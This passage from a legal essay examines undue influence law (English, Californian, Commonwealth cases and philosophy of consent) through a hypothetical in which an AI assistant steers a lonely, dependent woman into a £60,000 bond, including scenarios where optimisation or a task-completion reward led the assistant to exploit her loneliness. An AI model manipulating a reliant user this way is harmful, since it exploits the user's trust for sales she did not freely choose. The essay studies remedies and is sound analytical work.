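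If the suspicious facts make misuse only 17% likely, they are weak evidence on their own, and a judge who always found misuse on such facts would be wrong about five times in six. So where misuse is rare, the presumption needs further support. The defendant's failure to explain may itself be evidence against him, which fits Lord Nicholls's view that the presumption is a way of inferring what happened. Or perhaps courts should protect vulnerable people even if some innocent defendants lose as a result. Lord Justice Cotton took roughly that view in *Allcard v Skinner*, where he said that courts intervene in these cases on grounds of public policy and need not find that the recipient did anything wrong.

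The same arithmetic shows that the presumption would miss even strong steering in a single ordinary purchase. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a sponsored choice was about 2.7 times likelier with the persuasive, unlabelled chatbot than with a search engine. If an observer started with a 5% suspicion that the chatbot had been involved, seeing a sponsored choice would raise that suspicion only to about 13%. A system that sold people slightly worse versions of things they would have bought anyway would never trigger the presumption, however large their combined losses.

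### Why wills are different

If Ruth left the deployer £60,000 in her will, the presumption would not apply under English law, and the challenger would have to prove coercion. One justification is that a large gift is less suspicious in a will. Giving away nearly everything at 78 is strange, but everyone's property has to go to somebody at death, and relatives commonly drop hints about it. The person making a will also gives up nothing while she is alive.

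The Law Commission attributes the rule's weakness to the difficulty of proving undue influence. It often happens in private, the person who exerted it usually knows the most about it, and judges are likely to conclude that the person who made the will yielded to legitimate persuasion. The law firm Sinclair Gibson reports that people who dispute wills rarely make undue influence their main claim.

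Clause 15 of the Law Commission's May 2025 draft Bill would apply when a judge finds reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence. The judge would have to consider the suspect's conduct, any relationship of influence and the circumstances in which the will was made, and could then find undue influence "unless the contrary is proved on the balance of probabilities". The Commission's summary says that only the evidential burden would shift, but the clause's wording seems to shift the burden of persuasion, since a defendant who must prove the contrary loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The finding would also be discretionary, because the clause says that the judge "may" make it.

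The clause would do less about persuasive AI than the summary's phrase "freely formed intentions" suggests, because the Bill keeps the old definition of undue influence, which excludes convincing someone. If the transcripts showed that the assistant had convinced Ruth, they would therefore help the deployer.

None of this is law yet. Under its agreement with the Commission, the government should have responded in full within a year (The Gazette, *The Law Commission publishes recommendations to reform the law of wills*). The responsible minister, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons in June 2026 that the response would come "in due course" (Westminster Brief, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). After a House of Lords committee complained about the delay, she said work was progressing and her ministry would respond "as soon as possible" (Rose, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*,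 2026). British Columbia already has a statute that shifts the burden to the person relying on a will, and Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025) compares it with the English proposal.

Most American states also presume undue influence over wills. Reid Weisbord, a law professor at Rutgers, explains on the ACTEC Foundation's podcast for estate lawyers, *The New Undue Influence*, that the challenger must first prove a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances. The burden of persuasion then shifts to whoever defends the will.

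In *The Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence*, Spivack (2010) recounts *Estate of Lakatosh*, a 1995 Pennsylvania case with typical facts. An elderly woman came to depend on a man who did chores for her, and she had little real contact with anyone else. A few months after they met, he suggested that she give him power of attorney, and she did. She also made a new will that left him all but $1,000 of her estate. An AI assistant that is someone's main daily contact and can move her money is in much the same position, except that any legacy would go to its deployer.

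### Gifts to drafters and carers

California has both a common law presumption and a stricter statutory one. To raise the common law presumption, the challenger must prove a confidential relationship, active participation in preparing or signing the document, and an undue benefit, according to a 2019 judgment quoted by the legal research service Alexi. The statute, which begins at section 21380 of the state's Probate Code, relies mainly on who receives the gift. It presumes fraud or undue influence when a document gives property to the person who drafted it or to a carer of a dependent adult, with exceptions for some relatives and small gifts. A carer can rebut this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. A drafter cannot rebut it, but an independent lawyer's certificate can exempt the gift from the rule.

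Such a strict rule is reasonable for drafters because it burdens honest ones very little. A lawyer whose client really wants to leave her a house can send the client to another lawyer.

A rule about carers burdens honest people more. In *Bernard v. Foley* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that an earlier version of California's rule made no exception for carers who were already the person's friends (Horton, 2008). The state's Law Revision Commission then proposed limiting the rule to people who provide care as a paid occupation. Only a handful of states have such laws, according to *Toward a New Generation of "Caregiver Statutes"* (McWilliam, 2024), and early critics mainly objected that they restrict people's freedom to leave their property as they wish.

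California's definition of care includes companionship and help with finances, so it fits Ruth's assistant fairly well. But the rule protects only dependent adults, roughly those who can't meet their basic needs or whose mental deficits make it hard to manage money or resist influence. Ruth is not in either group, so the rule would not help her even if she lived in California and gave the deployer her savings.

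The drafter rule raises a more difficult question, because people can now ask an AI system to write their wills. Suppose a Californian asks her companion app to write hers, and the draft leaves $20,000 to the app's company so that it will preserve the companion after her death. The rule would defeat the gift if the company drafted the will. The company would say that she wrote it herself using its software, as she might use a word processor. That argument is good if she dictated the gift and the app corrected her spelling, but much weaker if the app proposed the gift or chose the amount, because the company's product then did what a human drafter does.

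Courts would also need to look at who used the software. If a neighbour asks a chatbot for a will that leaves him Ruth's house, and Ruth signs it, the neighbour should count as the drafter, because otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by having a free chatbot write the will.

The rule would not cover some of the most likely ways for a deployer to profit. It covers gifts, so it would not apply to a bond that the assistant sold at a fair price. It also might not apply to the fees of an affiliated trust company that the assistant had suggested as executor. Legislators couldn't simply extend the rule to all contracts, because most companies write their own terms of sale. But for wills and gifts, a deployer could easily follow the rule by having its system refuse to draft anything in the company's favour and send the user elsewhere.

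### How litigated cases end

Horton and Weisbord say in the ACTEC Foundation podcast that they examined 6,817 probate and trust matters in California and found 175 undue influence cases at trial level. Only nine went to a verdict, and another 121 settled. A judge decided eight of the nine without a jury, and the alleged wrongdoer won every time.

Horton and Weisbord examined whether California's newer laws had changed these outcomes. The laws include the special presumptions about drafters and carers, civil claims for elder abuse, and double damages plus legal fees when someone exerts undue influence in bad faith. Challengers relied on at least one of them in 100 of the 175 cases, though none won the new remedies in court. But California judges have to approve most settlements, so Horton and Weisbord could find the terms of 57. In those settlements, challengers who had relied on the newer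 laws received a larger share of what a complete victory would have brought, and the difference was statistically significant.

The laws seem to have worked mainly by giving challengers a stronger bargaining position. Lawyers may also have used them in cases that were already stronger, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a presumption from that of double damages. Nine verdicts are too few to show how hard a presumption is to rebut, but they suggest that an accused beneficiary has some chance at trial.

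Weisbord also points out that a wrongdoer risks little under the traditional rules. He keeps everything if nobody sues, and if somebody does, he may have to return what he took and pay his own lawyers. Some courts have let even unsuccessful defendants recover their legal costs from the estate. A company could weigh the same risks for thousands of customers at once, using better data.

Defendants also complain that the presumption makes them prove a negative. A daughter who nursed her mother for years can hardly prove, after her mother's death, that she never pressured her. Florida courts have spared dutiful children and spouses this burden, according to Downey Brand's *Should "Dutiful Children" and "Dutiful Spouses" Be Exempt*. The complaint is fair, but a defendant doesn't have to account for every conversation. In *Geffen v. Goodman Estate*, the brothers succeeded partly because they had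 seen little of their sister at the time. Other defendants can show that the giver had long-standing reasons of her own or took independent advice.

### Missing witnesses and missing logs

A deployer can prove a negative much more easily than the daughter can, because it can keep the transcripts, the assistant's instructions, the list of products the assistant could choose from and the commission on each. Since the presumption exists partly to make up for missing witnesses, these records might seem to make it unnecessary. A judge who can read what happened doesn't need to infer it from the size of the transaction, and Ruth's lawyers can ask the court to order disclosure.

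That argument holds when the judge has the whole record and can make sense of it. But Ruth would have to sue before she knew what the record contained. Her lawyers would charge her for reading two years of daily conversations, and those conversations wouldn't show why the assistant picked the bond. To find that out, her lawyers would have to ask for internal documents whose existence they could only guess at. If she had to prove misuse unaided, the deployer would have a reason to keep as few records as possible.

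A presumption reverses that incentive, because the deployer needs the records to defend itself. Its failure to produce them would also be much stronger evidence of misuse than the daughter's failure to produce a witness. Suppose the defendant has no good evidence of how the transaction with a 17% chance of misuse came about. The figures are again illustrative.

| Defendant | No good evidence, if honest | No good evidence, if not | Likelihood ratio | New chance of misuse |
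|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter who nursed her mother | 60% | 80% | 1.3 | 21% |
| Deployer that normally logs everything | 2% | 50% | 25 | 83% |

Most honest daughters have no good evidence to rebut the presumption, so lacking it is only weak evidence against any one of them. An honest deployer that logs everything almost always has such evidence, so a gap in its logs for exactly the relevant week is highly suspicious. If deployers normally keep records, the presumption is therefore more accurate against them than against the relatives and carers for whom judges developed it.

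Courts have long treated missing evidence this way. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and returned only the empty setting. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. In Ruth's case, the equivalent would be to assume that any missing conversation was as damaging to the deployer as it could plausibly have been.

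The main objection is privacy. Companies have good reasons to delete intimate conversations, users may ask them to, and some systems run entirely on the user's device. If 30% of honest deployers lacked records for such reasons, the ratio in the table would fall from 25 to about 1.7, and a missing record would be weak evidence. A company that deletes everyone's chats after 30 days, and says so, has not hidden anything by deleting Ruth's. But if it sold her a ten-year bond in one of those chats, it had an obvious reason to keep that conversation and the facts behind the recommendation. A penalty for missing records is fair if it is limited to large transactions like this one and doesn't apply to anything the user chose to delete.

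If the deployer produces a complete record showing a fair comparison of products and no pressure, then on Lord Nicholls's view it has rebutted the inference and should normally win. On Lord Justice Cotton's view, a court might still want to discourage companies from selling to people who depend on their systems, although even he allowed a recipient to rebut the presumption by showing that the giver had acted freely. Lord Nicholls's view is easier to defend here, because honest deployers would have little reason to keep complete records if they lost despite having them.

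Complete records would also have a drawback for Ruth. To defend itself, the deployer might show a court two years of her private conversations, including what she said about her health and family, and fear of this could stop her from suing. A judge could reduce this risk by having an independent expert search the records and report only what is relevant to the sale.

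## Who answers when the influence came from a machine

Suppose the deployer's complete records show that nobody at the company planned what happened to Ruth. Its managers told the assistant to be helpful and to sell more bonds. Software then tried different ways of raising the subject and kept the ones that sold best. The best was to wait for an evening when the customer said she was lonely. No employee knew about this, so the deployer can argue that nobody misused any influence.

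### Whether misuse requires intention

Simpler software of this kind already exists. Michael Klenk, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), describes tools that test different versions of a web page and automatically adopt the most successful one. A site owner who only wants more sales can unintentionally end up with a manipulative page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to classify influence like this, and they lead to different conclusions about Ruth.

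| View | Did the assistant manipulate Ruth? |
|---|---|
| Manipulation requires no intention | Possibly, whatever anyone intended |
| Manipulation requires an intention | No, since nobody intended it |
| Machines manipulate only in a looser sense | It did something like manipulation |
| Manipulation is influence without concern for how it works | Yes, because the software kept whatever sold |
| A system manipulates if its designer took too little care to prevent it | Yes, if the company should have checked |

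Requiring an intention for manipulation would suit the deployer, but it gives odd results even for people. Small children seem to manipulate their parents before they can form very complicated intentions. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, but Manne thinks she is still manipulating them. Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it.

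Threats raise the same issue. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) imagines a person who expects to lose control and smash the victim's glasses unless the victim submits to a pinch. The person warns the victim out of concern and isn't trying to control anybody. If the victim agrees to the pinch to save the glasses, the consent is still invalid.

If manipulation requires no intention, something else has to distinguish it from influences like good weather, which also makes people spend money. Defining a looser kind of manipulation for machines gives the assistant's conduct a name but doesn't show whether Ruth gets her money back. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) offers a more useful definition of intent, in which a system has an intent to influence if it reliably acts on its incentives to manipulate. This implies nothing about whether the system has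 a mind, and the paper stresses that designers remain responsible. An engineer could test for such an intent by checking whether the assistant stops waiting for lonely evenings once bond sales no longer count towards its score.

Klenk's own proposal, the fourth in the table, defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. The software fits this definition well, since it kept the lonely-evening approach because it sold bonds, and would have kept it even if the bond were terrible. The definition may be too broad for everyday life, because it also covers a shop that plays cheerful music simply because it works. That matters less in a case of undue influence, where a judge has already found that Ruth relied on the assistant and that the purchase calls for explanation. People expect a trusted adviser, unlike a shop,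 to show them reasons.

Klenk also doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why the speaker says it. A judge would therefore need to see the sales target and the software's test results as well as Ruth's transcripts.

English judges can decide Ruth's case without finding that anyone intended to manipulate her. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls treated persuasion as improper if the resulting consent could not fairly count as "the expression of a person's free will", so the test concerns Ruth's decision. He also said that influence must have been misused, but a husband who puts himself first in decisions his wife has left to him fails in candour and fairness even if he never plans to harm her. The Hare Krishna founders likewise lost the house they had accepted, although the judge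 found no exploitation. If customers rely on a company's software for advice and the company lets it use whatever tactics sell, the company has put its own interests ahead of theirs, whether or not anyone there knew about Ruth's lonely evenings.

The designer's carelessness matters more for compensation and punishment than for whether Ruth gets her £60,000 back. If she had to prove carelessness, a careful company could keep money that its system had obtained improperly. How much a company should pay beyond returning the money may well depend on what its people knew. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades the people behind an AI system on the criminal law's scale of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and compares them to people responsible for a child or a domestic animal. It relies on Elizabeth Anscombe's point that people who intend an end also intend the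 means they take to it. That point applies to managers who saw the test results and left the software running. Managers who never looked did not choose the means in the same way, so recklessness describes them better.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would let a court attribute intention to an AI system based on its designers' or user's aims, the nature of the product, or its foreseeable effects. It accepts that a machine will generally not meet a criminal test that requires a guilty mind. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes clear that how to judge influence with no identifiable human intention behind it is still an open question in philosophy, but a judge can return Ruth's money without answering it.

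### Whether the assistant's words are the company's

A deployer might admit that its assistant behaved improperly but deny that the company did. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

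Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal reached these conclusions without any information from the airline about how the chatbot worked.

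A small-claims decision about a wrong answer carries little authority in a case like Ruth's, especially since her assistant may have told her nothing false. But its reasoning about responsibility doesn't depend on the answer being false. If the assistant's words are the deployer's words, the deployer is also responsible for the assistant's choice of which evening to say them.

The deployer could still reply that the assistant pays Ruth's bills and is therefore her agent. But a solicitor also acts for a client, and has to justify accepting a gift from that client.

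### When someone else has the money

If the deployer sells Ruth its own bond, the company that influenced her also has her money, and she can bring an ordinary claim of undue influence. But an assistant could also recommend a bond from an advertiser that pays for the recommendation, or from a seller that has never heard of the deployer. That seller may have described the bond honestly and filled an order from a willing customer.

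English judges used to let a person escape a bargain induced by a third person's misuse of influence only if the other party knew about the misconduct. The other party did not have to check for it. The House of Lords changed this for guarantees in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*. A husband wanted an overdraft for a company in which he had an interest and his wife had none. She signed a second mortgage on their home without reading it, because he had falsely told her that it was limited to £60,000 and would last only three weeks. The overdraft passed £154,000, but the bank could enforce the mortgage only up to £60,000, even though it had not deceived her itself.

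Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a bank is put "on inquiry" when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, because on its face the guarantee gains her nothing, and because such guarantees carry a substantial risk that the husband has wronged her to get her signature. The bank must then take steps to make that wrong less likely, mainly by seeing that she gets legal advice. If it doesn't, the law treats it as knowing about any claim she has against her husband. Lord Nicholls later admitted that "on inquiry" is a misnomer, because the bank doesn't have to inquire into anything.

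*CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, which the House of Lords decided at the same time, shows the limit. The husband wanted the money for shares, but the lender understood that the couple were borrowing jointly to buy a second home. The wife proved her husband's undue influence but still lost to the lender, because a joint loan for a home gave the lender no reason to be suspicious.

In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls simplified the rule. The Court of Appeal had held that a bank was on inquiry only if it knew that the couple lived together or that the wife trusted her husband with her finances. He thought this would leave banks unsure whether they were on inquiry, and held that a bank is on inquiry whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts or anyone guarantees another person's debts for non-commercial reasons. Most of these guarantors are acting freely. The threshold is low because the bank then has to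 do little, and meeting it doesn't mean that anybody has misused influence.

The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) extended the rule to mixed loans. The bank had lent £384,000 to Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner. It knew that £39,500, about a tenth of the loan, would pay off his car loan and credit card, but not that another £142,000 would go to his former wife. Three lower courts looked at the loan as a whole and decided that the bank was not on inquiry. The Supreme Court held that it was, because a bank is on inquiry whenever a more than trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan pays one borrower's debts. Lady Simler reasoned that a bank either has to take the protective steps or doesn't, so the test for requiring them should also be yes or no. She also thought lenders with many applications would find a clear rule easier to apply than judging each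 loan individually.

The unconnected seller of Ruth's bond would probably be safe under these cases. Ruth gets interest in return for her money, whereas a guarantor usually gets nothing. Lord Nicholls also described guarantees as a class of contract with special features. If the risk of undue influence between husbands and wives isn't enough to put a lender on inquiry about every joint loan, the risk that an assistant has influenced its user can hardly put a shop on inquiry about every purchase.

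The advertiser is in a weaker position. It paid the deployer to recommend its bond, so it knows that Ruth's adviser had a reason to favour it. Ruth might also show that the deployer was acting as the advertiser's agent, which is a separate ground for setting a deal aside under *O'Brien*. Judges could extend the *Waller-Edwards* approach by putting a seller on inquiry whenever it pays more than a trivial sum to the company whose assistant advised the buyer. This rule would be easy to apply because sellers know whom they pay.

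Human brokers also take commission. Sellers would object that most of their customers are not victims, but neither are most wives who sign guarantees. A fixed minimum purchase price could exclude small purchases such as the tea.

### Two philosophers on third-party coercion

Law and philosophy may treat the innocent seller's case differently, because judges also have to decide who bears a loss. In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener (2022) focuses on whether the recipient of consent wrongs the person who gives it. He uses Joseph Millum's case of a man who threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo at a particular parlour. The tattooist has no interest in tattooing her and can't stop the threat, and she asks him to go ahead because she prefers a tattoo to a beating.

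Millum thinks the woman's consent to the tattoo is invalid, but that the tattooist may proceed because she and the tattooist have reasonably decided together. Kiener thinks her consent is valid. She can resent the man who threatened her, but she can't demand an apology from the tattooist, so the tattooist hasn't wronged her. For Kiener, coercion invalidates consent when the recipient used coercion to obtain it, but not when coercion merely motivated it, so the distinction depends on the recipient's behaviour.

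Dougherty also thinks that consent can survive a third party's threat, but for a different reason. In one case, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to do it. Her consent is valid because, given the threat, she sincerely wants the teapot smashed. In another case, the bully will smash her glasses unless she *asks* a stranger to pinch her. The request alone will save the glasses, so she doesn't want the pinch itself, and a stranger who knows this and pinches her anyway wrongs her. On Dougherty's account, consent given only because of an illegitimate penalty is normally invalid, unless it sincerely authorises the other person to act.

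Both accounts concern penalties for refusing, and nobody threatened Ruth, so they apply to her only by analogy. Kiener's extends to her case fairly easily. The unconnected seller resembles the tattooist, while the advertiser, who paid for the influence, looks more like someone who used it to obtain her consent. Dougherty's exception for sincere requests fits her case badly. A woman under threat still knows what she would want without the threat, but manipulation can change what a person wants. Ruth's request for the bond may be sincere because the assistant influenced her for two years. If sincerity were enough, more thorough manipulation would make the seller's position safer.

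*Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty 2020) gives the person who consents much more protection. It holds that her consent is invalid if she gives it because she believes, or partly believes, that refusal would bring an illegitimate penalty, even if the belief is false and the recipient knows nothing about it. Suppose Ruth bought the bond because she feared the assistant would otherwise stop paying her bills, which would wrong her. The unconnected seller would then have no valid permission to take her money, however honestly it behaved. Dougherty admits to "riding roughshod over the consent-receiver".

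English law is closer to Kiener here, since a seller with no reason for suspicion keeps the bargain. But an honest lender can lose its bargain just for failing to take the required steps. This is hard to explain if the only question is whether the lender wronged the guarantor. It makes more sense as a way to place the loss on the party that could most easily have reduced the risk.

### When the system had an aim of its own

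Now suppose the deployer gains nothing from bond sales and never asked for any. The assistant's developers rewarded it for completing tasks, and it learned to talk customers into transactions because each one counted as a completed task. It sold Ruth a bond from an unconnected company, and no person had wanted the sale before it happened.

Ruth is least protected when nobody planned the system's aim. Her decision is no freer than if the company had planned everything, so a court could still find undue influence under Lord Nicholls's free-will test. That finding is less certain, because the deployer did not put its own interests ahead of hers in any ordinary sense. Even if she succeeds on that point, her money is with a seller that knew nothing of the influence, so she would have to seek compensation from the deployer. Her claim would then depend heavily on whether the deployer had been careless.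 A company that had seen the assistant push unnecessary transactions during testing would find it hard to defend itself. One that had tested thoroughly and found nothing might owe her nothing, unless a court imposed a stricter duty, such as the fiduciary duties that Marks proposes.

### Undoing the transaction

If Ruth can set the purchase aside, she returns the bond and any interest she has received, and gets her £60,000 back. That right is worth little if the seller has gone bankrupt, which is another reason to want a claim against the deployer.

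A court may also undo only part of a transaction. The bank in *O'Brien* could enforce its mortgage up to £60,000 because the husband had told his wife that was the limit. In *Waller-Edwards*, the UK Supreme Court left the remedy to the parties or, if they couldn't agree, the county court, so it did not decide how much of the mortgage still binds Ms Waller-Edwards. A partial remedy would be hard to work out for Ruth if the assistant told her nothing false, because she never believed she was agreeing to a smaller amount. She might have put £10,000 into the bond if she had read a leaflet instead, but nobody can observe what she would have done.

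Other kinds of consent can't be undone. Suppose a companion app talks a lonely man into cosmetic surgery, and the surgeon knows nothing about the app and explains the operation properly. After the operation, a court can't restore the man's old face. By analogy with Kiener's view, the surgeon probably had valid permission and did no wrong. The man could seek damages from the app's deployer, but they would be hard to calculate. In the Air Canada case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt paid and the $979.48 Moffatt should have paid. There is no similar way to calculate damages for an operation that the patient would otherwise have refused.

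Disclosing data is almost as hard to undo. If an assistant persuades Ruth to share her medical history with an insurer, a court can order the insurer to delete the file, but people who have read it will still know what it says. A vote is even harder to undo, because nobody can find the vote that a chatbot produced in a secret ballot, and annulling the election would cancel everyone else's vote too. The petition signatures that Hackenburg and colleagues obtained with AI would be easier to undo, because campaigners can take a name off a petition.

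### Between void and voidable

In *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, Faraoni (2024) argues that English and Italian contract law miss an important form of AI manipulation even when they could undo the deal. An AI system can find a motive that will make a person sign, then strengthen that motive without deceiving them. Contract law generally treats motive as irrelevant, so the contract stands. Faraoni would make motive part of consent when an AI system has manipulated it, and would give the resulting contract a new status between void and voidable, called "para-void".

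The gap is smaller for Ruth than for many others. Judges in undue influence cases already ask how an intention was produced, so her motives are relevant, and her two years of dependence give her a relationship of influence to rely on. A shopper who meets a persuasive chatbot once has no such relationship, so the readers whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered towards sponsored books would have no claim in undue influence, however it affected their motives.

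A public ban on manipulation doesn't necessarily fill the gap either, because someone still has to decide whether contracts produced by manipulation are binding. Faraoni's *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* starts from the premise that the EU's AI Act prohibits such manipulation but doesn't apply in England, and that people will sign manipulated contracts even where a ban exists.

Neither existing status, void or voidable, suits manipulated contracts very well. If they were void, Ruth would lose a bond she might want to keep, and a seller whose own system had manipulated her could use that to escape a bad bargain. If they were voidable, they would bind Ruth for as long as she was content. An intermediate status could reverse that default without letting the seller out. For example, the contract could have no effect against Ruth until she confirmed it, but bind the seller if she did.

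But nobody could tell from the contract whether it had this status, because that might depend on training records that neither Ruth nor a seller with no ties to the assistant's deployer had ever seen. An honest seller could discover years later that it had never been entitled to her money. It would be fairer to limit the new status to deployers selling their own products and to sellers that pay them for recommendations, since they can find out how the assistant sells. These deployers and sellers would also have to keep the assistant out of the confirmation, because it could otherwise obtain Ruth's second yes the same way it obtained the first.

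## When independent advice frees a decision

A court could learn more from Ruth's second yes if someone other than the assistant had talked to her first. Independent advice comes from someone who is free of the influence and has no interest in the outcome. It is the most obvious way to rebut the presumption of undue influence, though the Privy Council, then the highest court for Britain's colonies, said in *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929) that it is not the only one. A company can buy advice in bulk, so it is tempting to treat a meeting with an adviser as proof that the customer decided freely.

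### Informing and freeing

An adviser can inform a client, by making sure she understands what she is signing, or free her to make her own decision. Maher and Puttick (2020), in *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, organise the case law around this difference. They also ask whether a court looks at the client's actual state of mind or only at what the other side reasonably believed.

Whether informing someone also frees her to decide depends on what was wrong with her consent. If she signed a guarantee because she could hardly read English, a clear explanation solves the whole problem. If someone threatened her, an explanation does very little, because an adviser can rarely give her better options. If she was under undue influence, she may need no explanation at all. Lord Nicholls said in the House of Lords that advice normally gives people a proper understanding of what they are about to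 do, but whether it also has "an emancipating effect" is a question of fact in each case.

Ruth read and understood the terms of the bond before she agreed to buy it, so an adviser who only explained them would add nothing. She needs to hear whether putting two-thirds of her savings into it is a good idea. Maher and Puttick think this kind of advice is the most likely to free someone from another's influence. They cite Lord Justice Millett, who said in 1997 that a person with influence can rely on the client's having been advised only if the adviser knew all the material facts and considered whether the transaction was wise. In their summary, the client must also act on the advice, since the influence that made her want the deal may make her ignore the adviser.

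### Approval or explanation

Judges have disagreed about how far an adviser must go. In *Powell v Powell* (1900), a stepmother put strong moral pressure on a girl who was only just 21 to make a substantial settlement of property. Mr Justice Farwell held that it was not enough for an adviser to explain the documents and check that she wished to sign if she was too much under her stepmother's influence to decide for herself. In *Etridge* (1998), the Court of Appeal turned this into a general duty. A solicitor had to be satisfied that the client was free of improper influence, and had to start by asking whether the transaction would make sense for someone free of it. A solicitor who was not satisfied had to advise against the transaction, refuse to act further if the client persisted, and tell the bank about the refusal.

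*Re Coomber, Coomber v Coomber* (1911) set a lighter standard. A widow had transferred the family business to the son who had helped his father run it, and after her death the elder son challenged the transfer. His side argued that an adviser must protect a giver against himself, according to vLex's *Re Coomber. Coomber v Coomber*. The judges rejected the appeal without needing to hear the other side. They thought the widow had done what she believed her husband would have wanted. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton did not accept that "independent and competent advice means independent and competent approval". A disinterested person had to explain the act and its consequences clearly, and a competent adult could then decide.

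In *Etridge*, the House of Lords preferred *Coomber*. Lord Nicholls treated *Powell* as a case about a girl who was barely an adult, and said that a wife may make a financially unwise decision for reasons of her own. A solicitor who thinks the deal is bad should tell her so and explain why, but should refuse to act only if it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

Lord Nicholls's other reasons were practical. Most wives who guarantee their husbands' debts are acting freely, and many would be outraged by the questions a solicitor would have to ask before certifying that nobody had unduly influenced them. Solicitors are also poorly equipped to find out and usually lack the necessary material, so the inquiry would be expensive and inconclusive, and the husband would have to pay for it. He concluded that this would be out of proportion to what was presumably a small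 number of wrongs.

These are good reasons not to make a bank investigate a marriage. Maher and Puttick accept them, and would let a lender rely on a reasonable belief that the wife was acting freely. But they point out that the same reasons don't stop her solicitor from advising on whether the deal is wise. A solicitor could read the husband's loan application and the bank's offer, assess the short-term risks, and refer her to a financial specialist about the rest.

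The deployer can't rely on the lighter standard for banks, because the banks in *Etridge* had not influenced anybody, whereas the deployer's own assistant talked Ruth into buying its affiliate's bond. Maher and Puttick find it fairly well settled that when the person with the influence is also defending the transaction, the advice must actually have freed the client from that influence. *Coomber* fits this a little awkwardly, because the son who received the business was also defending the transfer. But his mother had an evident motive of her own and didn't need to be freed from anything, whereas Ruth had no interest in bonds until the assistant raised the subject. An unconnected seller would have a much better claim to be treated like a bank, if the law required it to do anything.

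### What the solicitor and the lender must do

Lord Nicholls set out a "core minimum" for the solicitor's advice. The solicitor first explains that the meeting is happening so that the bank can rely on it if the wife later says that her husband overbore her or that she didn't understand. The solicitor must warn her that she could lose her home and go bankrupt. The solicitor also tells her the purpose, amount and main terms of the loan, how much she could be liable for, and that the bank might lend more without asking her. They discuss what she owns and whether the couple could repay the debt another way. The solicitor must state clearly that the choice is hers alone, then ask whether she wants to go ahead or negotiate. The meeting takes place face to face, in plain language, without the husband present.

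The lender has four steps to take:

1. Write to the wife directly and ask her to choose a solicitor. The letter must explain that, once the solicitor has confirmed giving the advice, she should not be able to dispute that the documents bind her. The lender waits for her reply.
2. Send the solicitor the financial facts, with the husband's consent. These include his present debts, the purpose and terms of the new loan, and any written application he made.
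3. Tell the solicitor about any suspicion that the husband has misled her or that she is not acting freely.
4. Obtain the solicitor's written confirmation.

Most of these steps inform the wife. Only the private meeting, the reminder that she has a choice and the warning about suspicions do much to counter influence. A lender that follows the steps is normally protected even if the solicitor advises her badly, because the solicitor acts for the wife and answers to her alone. The lender loses this protection if it knows, or ought to have realised, that she did not receive proper advice.

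The third step would require far more of a deployer than of a bank. A bank rarely knows what a husband has said at home, but the deployer has a record of everything its assistant said to Ruth. If the deployer had to pass on its grounds for suspicion, it would have to tell her adviser that the assistant proposed the bond, that the affiliate profits from it, and that she talks to the assistant every day.

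Lord Nicholls allowed the wife to use her husband's solicitor if no conflict of interest arose. He recognised that she might speak less freely and the solicitor might put the husband first without noticing. But a separate solicitor costs more, and she may prefer one who knows the family. Mr Justice Farwell was stricter in *Powell*. In the passage Alexi quotes, he said a solicitor must be "independent of the donee in fact, and not merely in name", and that one who acts for both sides cannot be. His rule suits Ruth better, because the adviser who knows her best is the assistant.

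### Missing facts and ignored warnings

Advice from an honest adviser can still fail to help. In *Inche Noriah*, a very old woman who could not read gave land in Singapore to her nephew by marriage, who managed all her affairs. A lawyer explained the deed to her before she signed it. *Fiduciary Relationships*, an account of the case on a Canadian estate lawyer's site, says that he acted in good faith but did not know that the gift was almost everything she owned, and did not explain that she could keep the land while she lived and leave it to her nephew by will. SupremeToday's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir Versus Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928) records that the trial judge set the gift aside and the local appeal court restored it. The Privy Council agreed with the trial judge.

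Mrs Gill, one of the wives in the *Etridge* appeals, met the family solicitor privately to discuss a charge on her home. They both believed it would secure £36,000, but it secured £100,000. She had said that the couple could easily afford the smaller sum, but they could not afford the larger one. She lost in the House of Lords. Auchmuty (2010), in *Judgment*, rewrote the decision as an imaginary extra member of the court and would have let Mrs Gill win. *Judgment* compares the solicitor to a junior doctor who obtains a patient's consent to an operation without knowing that it is unusually risky.

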